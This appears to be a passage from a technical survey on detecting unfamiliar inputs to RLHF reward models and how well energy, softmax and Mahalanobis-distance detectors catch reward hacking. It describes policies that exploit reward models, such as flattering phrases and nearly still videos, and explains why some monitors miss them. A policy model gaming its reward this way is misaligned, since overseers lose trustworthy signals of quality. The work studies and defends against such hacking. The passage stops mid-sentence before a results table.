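A calibrated reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right in 80% of the comparisons where its confidence is 80%. The calibration error in the table is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten groups of comparisons with similar confidence and weighted by group size.

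When only a few words of the responses had changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With more changes, confidence also fell sharply, to about the level of accuracy. As a result, the calibration error was lower on badly damaged responses than on normal English ones.

Good calibration on such text doesn't make the rewards useful. A model that gives every pair a confidence of 50% and is right half the time has no calibration error, but it can't choose between responses. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original human preference may no longer apply once most words are random. Slightly damaged responses are harder for an operator to handle, because the reward model is overconfident on them and the energy score detects the shift least well.

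### One preference at three levels

LeVine and colleagues did not test what happens when both rewards rise or fall together. The rewards in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Rewards | Probability of preferring the first response | Energy score S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | −1.31 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.731 | 1.69 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.731 | −6.31 |

The preference is the same in all three rows, but the energy score differs by up to 8. We can separate the two influences by rewriting the score as

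S = −(r₀ + r₁)/2 − log(2 cosh((r₀ − r₁)/2))

The first term is the negative of the two rewards' average, which the pairwise loss does not constrain. The training comparisons constrain only the gap between the rewards, which determines the second term.

Suppose the rewards of 6 and 5 belong to responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, perhaps by using a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates. These are the responses an operator most needs to catch, but the energy score ranks them as the most in-distribution of the three pairs.

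For a single response, the energy score is −r, so a threshold on energy is a threshold on reward. Best-of-N therefore always returns the response that the detector scores as most in-distribution. Reinforcement learning gradually has the same effect, because any update that raises the reward lowers the energy.

In one such training run, Hong, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The reward from that model kept rising, but the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training. An energy detector would have rated the responses as more and more familiar during that time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent validation. A detector that flags only high energy misses all of these responses.

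An operator could also flag very low energy. This would catch some inflated rewards, but it would also flag excellent responses. An offset that varies between prompts would still move ordinary responses across either threshold.

Scoring a pair together causes another problem, because the higher reward dominates the sum. Rewards of 2 and 1 give S = −2.31. Lowering the second reward by 5, to −4, raises the score by only 0.31, to −2.00. The detector can therefore miss a strange response with a low reward when it is paired with a familiar one.

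### What steadies the level in a classifier

Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves a softmax classifier's probabilities unchanged, as *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) notes. The energy score does change with that constant, yet it works fairly well on images. One reason may be how gradient descent trains the last layer.

A classifier without bias terms computes the logit of class j as fⱼ = wⱼᵀh, where wⱼ is the weight vector of the class. If t is the correct class, the gradient of the loss is

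∂L/∂wⱼ = (pⱼ − 1)h for j = t, and pⱼh for every other class

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The gradients are −0.3h, 0.2h and 0.1h, which add up to zero. The gradients always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so plain gradient descent never moves the average of the weight vectors. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows this for the output layer of language models.

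The average of the class weight vectors stays at its random starting value, which is usually near zero when there are many classes. An input's average logit is the product of this vector and the input's features, so it tends to stay small. Energy then mostly measures how far the highest logits rise above a fairly stable level, although the average logit can still grow if the features do.

The result also depends on the training algorithm. Most language model developers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the updates no longer cancel. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's smaller experiments with Adam, the length of the average vector grew to between 63% and 82% of a token vector's typical length. When all tokens shared the same step sizes, it stayed between 1% and 3%.

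A reward model has only one weight vector w, and its reward is r = wᵀh. Hong, Lee and colleagues give the gradient for a preferred response with features h⁺ and a rejected one with features h⁻:

∂L/∂w = −σ(r⁻ − r⁺)(h⁺ − h⁻)

Training moves w towards whatever features distinguish winners from losers, and no other weight vectors move in the opposite direction to keep an average in place. Training therefore raises the reward of any response that has those features, including an unfamiliar one. If polite responses usually won, extremely polite nonsense may get a high reward.

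Developers can anchor the reward level themselves by adding a penalty during training. Hong, Lee and colleagues penalise the square of the average reward in each batch, and with this penalty the gold reward kept improving throughout the reinforcement learning run. The penalty controls the overall level but doesn't fix the level for each prompt. For example, a batch with rewards of 6 and 5 for one prompt and −5 and −6 for another averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed a penalty that acts on each pair of responses. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to a widely used training library, describes this penalty as an option that is off by default.

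The energy score works only if unfamiliar responses get low rewards, and an anchor does not ensure this. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that as inputs become less familiar, the predictions of fine-tuned language models move towards a default determined by the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. If pairwise reward models behave the same way, unfamiliar responses will get low rewards when the unfamiliar responses in the training data usually lost their comparisons, but not necessarily otherwise.

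### When a French summary deserves its low score

Someone who asks for a summary of an English text probably wants it in English. If so, a French summary is a worse answer and should get a low reward. The energy score would flag the summary for its poor quality, even if the reward model had been trained on thousands of similar ones.

Training experiments support the idea that the choice of language is part of the preference. *CroCo* (2026) trained language models on preference pairs in which the two responses were in different languages. When the prompt was in the language of the rejected response instead of the preferred one, performance fell in six of seven languages, with the largest drop in French (4.7 points).

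But a mismatch between the languages of the prompt and the summary can't fully explain LeVine and colleagues' results. If it did, French summaries would be harder to detect when the prompts were also French. Instead, the AUROC for French rose from 0.743 with English prompts to 0.793 with French ones, and it also rose for German and Spanish. The reward model seems to give lower rewards to text in these languages even when the prompt and summary are in the same language.

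The quality of the translations may contribute. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that translating non-English responses before scoring them gave unreliable rewards, and suggested that translation had distorted the responses. A clumsy machine translation may also deserve a lower reward than the original. Responses written by fluent French speakers would help separate the effect of language from that of poor translation.

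### Softmax confidence and equally good answers

Maximum softmax probability avoids the offset because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

MSP = σ(|r₀ − r₁|)

All three pairs in the earlier table have an MSP of 0.731. A small gap between two rewards can mean that both responses are unlike the reward model's training data, or that both are familiar and about equally good. Two excellent summaries with rewards of 3.0 and 2.9 have an MSP of 0.525, close to the minimum of 0.5, so the detector would flag them. The detector can also miss a response that exploits the reward model. If that response has a reward of 6 and an ordinary one has a reward of 0, the MSP is 0.998, and the pair is classed as in-distribution.

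LeVine and colleagues found that energy detected random word changes better than MSP did. In their model, the level of the rewards was therefore useful for detecting the changes. The offset argument shows only that the training comparisons don't guarantee this, so another reward model with the same accuracy might behave differently.

### Choosing which examples to relabel

A weak detector may be more useful for choosing which comparisons to check than for rejecting responses, because a false alarm then adds only one extra judgment. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025) uses an energy-based OOD score to select examples that the reward model may have misjudged. An oracle, a more trusted source of preferences, judges these examples again. The new judgments are used to improve both the reward model and the policy, and the process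 repeats.

They report that the reward model improved on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons. The policy improved on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, according to one workshop version of the paper, and on the LM Eval Harness, a collection of language-model tests, according to the other. These results show that the whole process helps, but extra judgments from a trusted source would probably help even on randomly chosen examples. Isolating the energy score's contribution would require comparing it with a random selection of the same number of examples.

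If the score treats low rewards as OOD, as LeVine and colleagues' version does, the process will also tend to leave out responses with inflated rewards. The reward model would then get few corrections for the errors that reinforcement learning exploits.

### Other uses of the word "energy"

Several recent methods use an energy function to help decide which response is better, rather than to detect OOD inputs. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with an energy-based one because direct preference optimisation can have several best solutions, only one of which has the required linear relationship to the true reward. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses a learned energy to rank a language model's attempts at a reasoning problem.

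*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses energy for OOD detection, to decide whether a situation is familiar to a trained policy. The policy network outputs a logit for each possible action, so the method still has several competing outputs to work with, whereas a reward model gives only a single reward.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, model uncertainty about the reward. They add a small network to an existing reward model. It takes the features h of a prompt and response together with a possible reward r, and outputs a number f(h, r) that is higher when this reward is more plausible. The probability of a reward is then

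p(r | h) = exp(f(h, r)) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities of all possible rewards add up to 1. They do so for every h, however strange the response, so the distribution shows which rewards are plausible for a response but not how common such responses are. The level of f doesn't show this either. Adding any function of h to f multiplies the numerator and Z(h) by the same factor, which cancels, just as an offset c(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model.

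Lochab and Zhang train the network using the existing model's rewards as targets, after removing the roughly 25% of pairs that the model ranks differently from the human label. The network learns to distinguish rewards close to each target from others drawn at random around it. At test time, the method starts from the original reward and adjusts it in up to 50 small steps towards the most plausible value. If the original reward lies outside the range from −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point within the range instead.

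Rewards of 6 and −6 therefore both count as suspect, whereas the energy score would flag only the −6. But Lochab and Zhang chose the fixed range from the rewards their model usually gave, so an equally accurate model whose rewards were all 5 higher would need a different range.

The learned distribution was wider for ordinary chat than for reasoning, with average variances of 3.14 and 1.58 on RewardBench. Lochab and Zhang explain that open-ended requests have many acceptable answers, so a wider range of rewards is plausible. A familiar chat request can therefore produce a wide distribution.

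In the main tests, the method raised a 44-million-parameter reward model's accuracy in choosing the less harmful of two responses from 52.1% to 58.1% on RMB, another reward model benchmark. The model's average on RewardBench rose from 55.1% to 56.2%, although its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. During reinforcement learning, the adjusted rewards raised the peak gold reward and delayed reward hacking, but reward hacking eventually occurred with every method tested.

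## Distance in a reward model's hidden features

The energy score uses only a reward model's output, which is a single number. A distance-based detector can use the whole feature vector that the model computes before that output, which has thousands of values. Such distances worked much better than output scores on summarisation models. They are harder to justify on reward models, because training gives the features no classes to cluster around and most of the variation in the features doesn't affect the reward.

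### One direction out of thousands

A typical reward model computes the reward r = w·h from its features h and a weight vector w. Changing the features by Δ changes the reward by w·Δ, which is zero whenever Δ is perpendicular to w. With 4,096 features, there are therefore 4,095 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the reward. For example, if w = (1, 0), the feature vectors (2, 0) and (2, 50) both have a reward of 2, even if no training example had a second feature anywhere near 50. Energy and softmax confidence can't distinguish the two, because they depend on the features only through the reward.

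The Mahalanobis distance from the mean of a reference set takes every direction into account. With d features, the squared distance is a sum of d terms, and the reward supplies one of them:

M(h) = (r − r̄)² / Var(r) + (d − 1 other terms)

Here r̄ and Var(r) are the mean and variance of the reward on the reference set. The other terms measure deviations in feature combinations that are uncorrelated with the reward. On Gaussian reference data, each term averages 1.

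Suppose a hacked response has a reward 6 standard deviations above the mean but is otherwise ordinary. Its reward then contributes 36 to the squared distance instead of about 1. With 4,096 features, the squared distance of ordinary responses averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, so an extra 35 is barely noticeable. With 128 features, the standard deviation is 16, so an extra 35 is more than two standard deviations. A good response on an unusual topic may deviate a little in hundreds of directions and have a much larger distance than the hacked response.

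A distance shows how unusual the features are, but not which deviations matter for the reward. It takes examples to find that out. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a similar one containing a flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For three or four kinds of flaw that often fooled a given model, they averaged the difference in features between the flawed and the good responses. They then removed those directions from the weights:

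w_new = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space of the flaw directions and α sets the strength of the edit. The features stayed the same. On the targeted flaws, the models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on average, and on other flaws no model got worse by more than 2 points. The features had therefore distinguished many of the good and flawed responses all along, and the weights had combined them badly.

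### From class clusters to a single line

Class clusters result from how classifiers are trained. When a classifier is trained until it makes almost no errors, the features of each class converge towards the class mean, and the K class means spread out evenly in K − 1 dimensions, in a pattern called neural collapse. The features of the 150 intents in Podolskiy and colleagues' experiment came close to this pattern.

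Preference data has no such classes. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" can't replace them, because a response that beat a poor rival might have lost to a better one. The closest case researchers have studied is regression, in which a network predicts one or more numbers instead of a category. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that the last-layer features of such networks collapse to as many dimensions as there are numbers to predict. If there is only one number, the features lie close to a line.

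Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several layers before the output. For t target numbers, they measured

noise = 1 − (variance along the top t directions) / (total variance)

One of their networks estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, so t was 1. In its last layers, all but a small fraction of the variance lay along one direction, which lined up with the next layer's weights. Faces of different ages are then spread along a line, with no gaps between groups.

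Collapse could make detection much easier or much harder. If an unfamiliar photograph moves the features off the line, the Mahalanobis distance will be very large, because the reference data hardly varies in that direction. If the network maps the photograph onto the line, the distance adds no information beyond the predicted age. Collapse may also remove information the task needs. On five robot locomotion tasks, *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found higher test error in networks with highly collapsed features.

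Reward models may not collapse this far. The regression networks learned fixed targets with a squared-error loss, whereas the pairwise loss constrains only differences between rewards. Rangamani and Unal found that collapse requires weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Developers also often train reward models for only one pass through the data. A reward model's features probably form neither neat clusters nor a clean line, so a detector can't rely on either shape.

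### Compressing the features first

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, is designed to discard irrelevant variation before a detector measures any distance. Miao, Ding and colleagues have the network turn h into a Gaussian distribution over a shorter vector s, with 128 or 256 values. A small second network, the decoder, computes the reward from s. Training minimises

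L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + β (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

The first term is the usual pairwise loss. KL⁺ and KL⁻ measure how far the distributions of s for the preferred and the rejected response are from a standard Gaussian. This is an information bottleneck, because s can carry information about a response only by departing from the standard Gaussian, and every departure adds to the loss. For one value of s with mean m and standard deviation τ, the cost is

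½ (m² + τ² − 1 − log τ²)

A value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. If it instead encodes some property of a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3. With β = 0.1, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.23 to the loss, so encoding the property lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference prediction loss by more than 0.23. The bottleneck should also discourage reward offsets that vary between prompts, since s would have to encode information about the prompt that doesn't improve preference predictions.

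The bottleneck can keep a misleading cue that helps predict the training preferences, such as response length when judges usually chose the longer response. However, policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to weaken the length cue.

### Counting outliers during training

Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and examined their responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. In one example, an answer about soil for cacti went on to explain how to move a succulent outdoors.

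They computed the mean and covariance of s over the SFT model's responses. On all four models, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the SFT responses, while the other responses written after reinforcement learning mostly overlapped with the SFT responses. They show this in a large set of plots but don't report an AUROC or a rate of missed responses, so we can't compare their results directly with those for other detectors.

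The detector's threshold comes from a standard statistical result. If s has k values and follows a Gaussian distribution, its squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. For k = 128, the mean squared distance is 128, and only 1% of responses would exceed about 168. The detector flags responses above this 1% cutoff, and the share it flags is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

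When the language models were trained against a standard reward model, MOP, still computed from InfoRM's features, stayed low at first and later rose sharply. GPT-4 judged the responses better when training was stopped early based on MOP than when it continued to the end or used the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model. An operator could therefore use MOP to decide when to stop, even if a different reward model scores the responses.

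The false-alarm rate of 1% is only nominal. Miao and colleagues kept only the SFT responses inside a high-probability region to make the sample look more Gaussian. This makes the reference variance too small, and the test would probably flag some of the ordinary responses they left out as outliers. They applied a further transformation to s that makes hacked responses stand out more. A developer could avoid relying on the Gaussian assumption by setting the threshold on held-out SFT responses.

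The labels are a larger limitation because they mark conspicuous faults, such as repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant passages. A fluent response with a false claim or a missing caveat would count as normal under the instructions given to GPT-4, so the experiments don't show whether the distance would detect the flaws in Liu, Bo and colleagues' pairs.

### What happens without the bottleneck

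The most important result for existing reward models is a control experiment in which Miao and colleagues plotted a standard reward model's features the same way as InfoRM's. The responses were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier pattern is specific to InfoRM's compressed features, and that MOP and the penalty based on it apply only to those features.

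The control is a two-dimensional projection that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and it doesn't include Mahalanobis distances in the standard model's original features. A detector might do better in those features than the projection suggests. Still, the result fits the calculation with 4,096 features, where irrelevant variation hides a large change in the reward.

The bottleneck alone wasn't enough either. On Llama 2 7B with prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, only the Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from ordinary ones. The Euclidean distances of the two groups overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances of all responses were close to zero. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, neither adjusts for how much each value of s normally varies.

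A 2026 test on ordinary reward models also gives little support to simple distances. *Pessimism's Paradox* found that stronger penalties in DPO brought responses closer, in cosine distance, to the average of the reward model's training data. When reinforcement learning continued from those language models, the measure of reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, so the model whose responses were closest to that average later had the highest hacking score. But the experiment compared only three penalties, and three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six. The paper's plots are also hard to reconcile with its summary, because the gap between the reward and true performance was mostly negative.

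### Adding the distance to the reward

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. Reinforcement learning then maximises

r − γD

where D is the Mahalanobis distance of s from the SFT responses and γ is the strength of the penalty. The policy can choose quite different words from the SFT model at no cost, as long as the compressed features of the response remain typical.

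They justify the penalty by asking how wrong the reward could be. Assume that the reward is linear, r = w·s, and that training has produced an estimate ŵ of the true weights. The comparisons leave a range of weights possible, roughly those with

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ B

where Σ describes how much the training data varies in each direction and B sets the size of the range. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives is

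ŵ·s − √B × √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

The second square root is a Mahalanobis distance from zero, and replacing zero with the SFT mean gives the penalty. This partly answers the objection that a distance doesn't show which directions matter, because the weights are poorly determined in directions where the training data hardly varied. A large deviation in such a direction could make the reward badly wrong.

The argument requires Σ to be the covariance of differences between paired responses, because only those differences affect the pairwise loss. Miao and colleagues instead use the covariance of SFT responses, assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent samples from the SFT model, but the pairs in their experiments came from an existing dataset. The substitution would be seriously wrong for the BBC summariser whose pairs always contained two short or two long summaries. Length varies a lot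 among its SFT summaries but hardly at all within a pair, so the penalty would treat length as well covered even though the comparisons never determined its effect on the reward. The argument also assumes a linear decoder, and InfoRM's isn't linear.

GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained with and without the distance penalty. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties. "Drift penalty" means InfoRM with the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model.

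| Language model | Against no penalty, helpfulness | Against no penalty, harmlessness | Against drift penalty, helpfulness | Against drift penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28–24 | 39–16 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26–21 | 44–18 | 62–17 | 32–26 |
| Mistral 7B | 32–19 | 42–20 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32–28 | 35–20 | 51–17 | 32–28 |

On helpfulness prompts, the bottleneck accounts for most of the improvement over a standard reward model. With Llama 2, InfoRM without a penalty won 58.5% of comparisons against the standard model and lost 13.9%, and adding the distance penalty changed these figures only to 59.8% and 10.9%. The distance penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained. There, with both Llama 3 and Qwen, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won against a standard reward model with a drift penalty. With the distance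 penalty, it won more often on all four language models.

MOP also stayed low under the penalty, but this isn't independent evidence that hacking had stopped, because training had directly reduced the distance used to compute MOP. A policy could learn to write bad responses with typical features, so GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence.

A system can also use distance to change how it computes the reward. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. When the Mahalanobis distance from expert demonstrations is small, the system mostly uses this estimate. As the distance grows, it relies more on a cautious estimate from the most similar expert example, and beyond a set distance it also caps the result. The reference data contains only good behaviour, unlike preference data.

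### Generated videos in a region of high reward

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, observed what happens to a reward model's features as optimisation proceeds. They trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that had learned from comparisons of real videos. It scores the generator's internal representation of a video while this is still partly noise. With an extra loss term to keep the generator close to real videos, the results were:

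| Training steps | Average score, real videos | Average score, generated videos | Amount of motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The generator was learning to make nearly still videos that the reward model scored higher than real ones. Without the extra term, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

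In the reward model's features, generated and real videos became almost completely separate, with only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. Real videos had a wide range of scores and were ordered by score along one direction. Generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end, scoring about 0.9. An energy detector would have rated the generated videos as very familiar, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance from real videos would probably have flagged nearly all of them.

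That would not make it a detector of reward hacking, because the 1.3% compares generated videos with real ones, not hacked videos with good generated ones. Some of the separation may also have existed before training. By step 1,000, the generated videos were closer to one another than real videos were, so they would have looked typical compared with recent samples from the generator.

Su and colleagues respond by changing the reward model instead of flagging videos. Before each generator update, they update the reward model's last layers ten times on newly generated videos, training it to rank a good real video above both a generated one and a poor real one. The generator's loss also includes a feature distance, which pulls each generated video towards a real one made for the same prompt. The scores of real and generated videos then overlapped, and the generator's total on VBench, a test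 of video quality, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The method needs real examples that are reliably better than the generator's output, which may be harder to find for text.

### Training a second output to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A developer who knows where a reward model performs badly can train a detector for those cases. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, did this with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that chose the better response in 98% of RewardBench's chat comparisons but only 58% of its reasoning comparisons, which cover mathematics and code. They treated chat as in-distribution and reasoning as OOD, and added a second output to the unchanged model:

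p_OOD = σ(v·h)

The detector uses the same features as the reward but weights them with a new vector, v, that points in a different direction. The language model Llama 3 70B wrote the OOD training examples, so the detector needed no real ones. It classified 94.8% of test inputs correctly, compared with 95.2% for a version trained on real reasoning examples. The features therefore contain information about the input's type that the reward alone doesn't provide.

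Chat and code look very different, so the test was easy. It didn't include a distance or energy detector on the reward model. The same paper tested energy on a toxicity classifier, with online comments as the reference and school mathematics problems as OOD. Energy had an AUROC of 0.55, while a classifier trained on synthetic OOD examples had 1.00. But the developer had to tell the language model that wrote those examples what kind of OOD text to write, and Abbas and colleagues found detection harder when the OOD texts resembled the reference.

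The second output recognises a category of text, but does not show whether the reward is wrong. The reward model still ranks 58% of the reasoning pairs correctly, and a chat response that exploits it still belongs to the chat category. Abbas and colleagues suggest that OOD detection might help to identify when reward hacking begins, but leave this for future work. Other methods also use the reward model's internal activations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an auditor network trained on these activations to look for hacking directly, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how well a second network can predict them.

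## Unusual inputs and wrong scores are different things

An operator who monitors a reward model wants to know which rewards to distrust. An OOD detector can help only if its score tracks unfamiliarity and if unfamiliar inputs tend to get wrong rewards. Li and colleagues dispute that the scores track unfamiliarity at all in "Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions" (2025).

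### Distance and uncertainty as substitutes

Their argument concerns detectors built on a supervised model, one trained to predict labels. It has five premises:

1. OOD detection should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution than the reference data.
2. A supervised model has a reason to learn only what helps it tell its training classes apart.
3. Inputs from different distributions can therefore have the same features, and any score computed from those features must treat them alike.
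4. Where the features do differ, only some directions reveal the difference. Which directions these are depends on the OOD data, which the developer doesn't have.
5. Logits express how sure the model is about choosing among the labels it knows. It can be unsure about a familiar input and sure about an unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues conclude that one family of detectors measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and the other measures whether its label is uncertain. They also conclude that a better formula won't turn either into a test of where the input came from.

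They tested the claims about features on four classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each one, they trained a linear "oracle" to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of another image collection. A real detector never gets labelled OOD examples, so the oracle's error on new pictures should be a lower bound for any detector that uses the same features. The oracle still made errors on ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Even with the largest network in a later test, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The bound is only approximate because the oracle is linear. The Mahalanobis distance is quadratic, so it could in principle use differences that the oracle misses.

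Irrelevant directions also made detection worse. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But on one network, keeping only the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting two other collections.

In one small example, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. But when Mahalanobis distance on the network's features was used to detect photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had required the network to distinguish cats from vehicles but not from other furry animals, so its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely.

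The logit experiments tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, softmax confidence also accepted 66.5% of the OOD pictures on average, and the averages for energy and two other logit scores were above 60%. ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects caused the opposite error. They are in-distribution, but the models were unsure which label to choose, and the AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

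The evidence shows that these detectors aren't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that they always fail. A network that only has to recognise cats doesn't need to learn what distinguishes them from dogs, but it may learn this anyway, and several detectors reach AUROCs of about 0.9 on far-OOD images. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, whose features contain much more information than the preference labels require. This is why the second output that Abbas and colleagues added to a reward model could distinguish code from chat.

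### Four kinds of case

Another reply is to accept the argument but define OOD by performance, so that an input counts as OOD only if the model handles it badly. Li and colleagues, for example, took a classifier trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence implies another, and gave it pairs from SNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from image captions. Detectors using the logit scores accepted at least 95% of these pairs as familiar. Li and colleagues count that as a failure, but if the classifier judges the caption pairs correctly, a user would want the detectors to accept them.

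They concede part of this. They write that developers have to choose between detecting a shift and coping with it, and that the two goals can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of outlier images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in a changed form fell by more than 10%.

A reward can be right or wrong whether or not the input is unusual. These are examples of all four cases:

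| | The reward is right | The reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | A reward model trained on news summaries ranks an accurate summary above a vague one. | Reward models trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries disagree with the human choice in 29% of held-out comparisons. |
| **Unusual input** | A reward model still ranks most English summaries correctly after the prompts have been translated, with accuracy only 2 points lower. | A leading reward model gives a high score to a long response with gibberish in the middle. |

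The largest of the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 times was wrong in 29% of summary comparisons and 31% of dialogue comparisons. Some of these errors are probably noise in the human labels, since people disagree about summaries too. But an even larger reward model was wrong in only 20.5% of the summary comparisons, so noise can't explain all the errors. A perfect OOD detector would flag none of them, because every comparison came from the reference distribution.

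In an invented example, a reward model ranks 900 familiar pairs with 70% accuracy and 100 unfamiliar pairs with 60% accuracy. It makes 270 errors on the familiar pairs and 40 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar pairs and no others. It would catch 40 of the 310 errors (13%), and the other 60 flags would fall on pairs that the model ranked correctly.

This count treats all errors alike, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour responses whose rewards are too high. Unfamiliarity might therefore predict errors well on the responses that an optimiser selects, even if it predicts them poorly on ordinary responses.

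### Intervals that miss the right answer

The link between unfamiliarity and error is easiest to test where every input has a known right answer. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, did this for networks that, like a reward model, output a single number. Each network looked at an image and predicted a quantity, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They adjusted the intervals until this held exactly on validation images from the training distribution, and then changed the distribution:

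| Quantity | Change between training and test | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | About 90% |
| Number of cells | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 cells | About 59%, for an ensemble |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | From the end of a contraction to just before one | 60–80% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | 55–70%, for most methods |

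If the cell counts in the test images were spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half the images fell within the training range. Assuming the intervals still worked for those images, only about 27% of the intervals for the other images contained the true count. One of the methods, conformal prediction, has a mathematical guarantee of 90% coverage, but only if the test and calibration data come from the same source.

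Gustafsson and colleagues then added OOD detectors. One rejected an image if its nearest-neighbour distance was above the 95th percentile for validation images, and another applied the same kind of cutoff to feature density. If unfamiliarity explained the errors, the intervals for the remaining images should have contained the true value about 90% of the time again. The feature-based detectors did well compared with the other methods, but on many datasets the remaining intervals still contained the true value too rarely, so the detectors had accepted some images that the network got wrong.

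Nobody can run quite the same test on a reward model, because a response has no true reward on a fixed scale. But reward hacking resembles the cell images in one respect, because an optimiser pushes rewards beyond the range that the reward model produced on its training data, and the cell counters also failed beyond their training range.

### Subtracting unfamiliarity from the reward

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses best-of-N sampling with a reward model to test the link between unusual inputs and wrong scores. Its method, caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique for making agents explore, in which researchers train a network to predict features of each situation and reward the agent when the prediction is poor, which suggests that the situation is new. Caution instead subtracts the prediction error from the reward model's score.

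The target T(x, y) is the set of features that a frozen reward model computes for a prompt and response at its tenth layer. A smaller network P learns to predict them from the same text. Its training examples are responses that the language model itself wrote to the training problems of GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems, so these responses are the reference distribution. The adjusted reward is

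r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

and best-of-N returns the response for which this is highest. Nobody has to label anything, because the predictor needs only prompts and the model's own responses.

The responses came from Llama 3.2 3B, and the reward model was an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, like the one in LeVine and colleagues' tests of the energy score. An answer counted as correct if it matched the known solution. The tests also included MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the best result for any N up to 512 in brackets:

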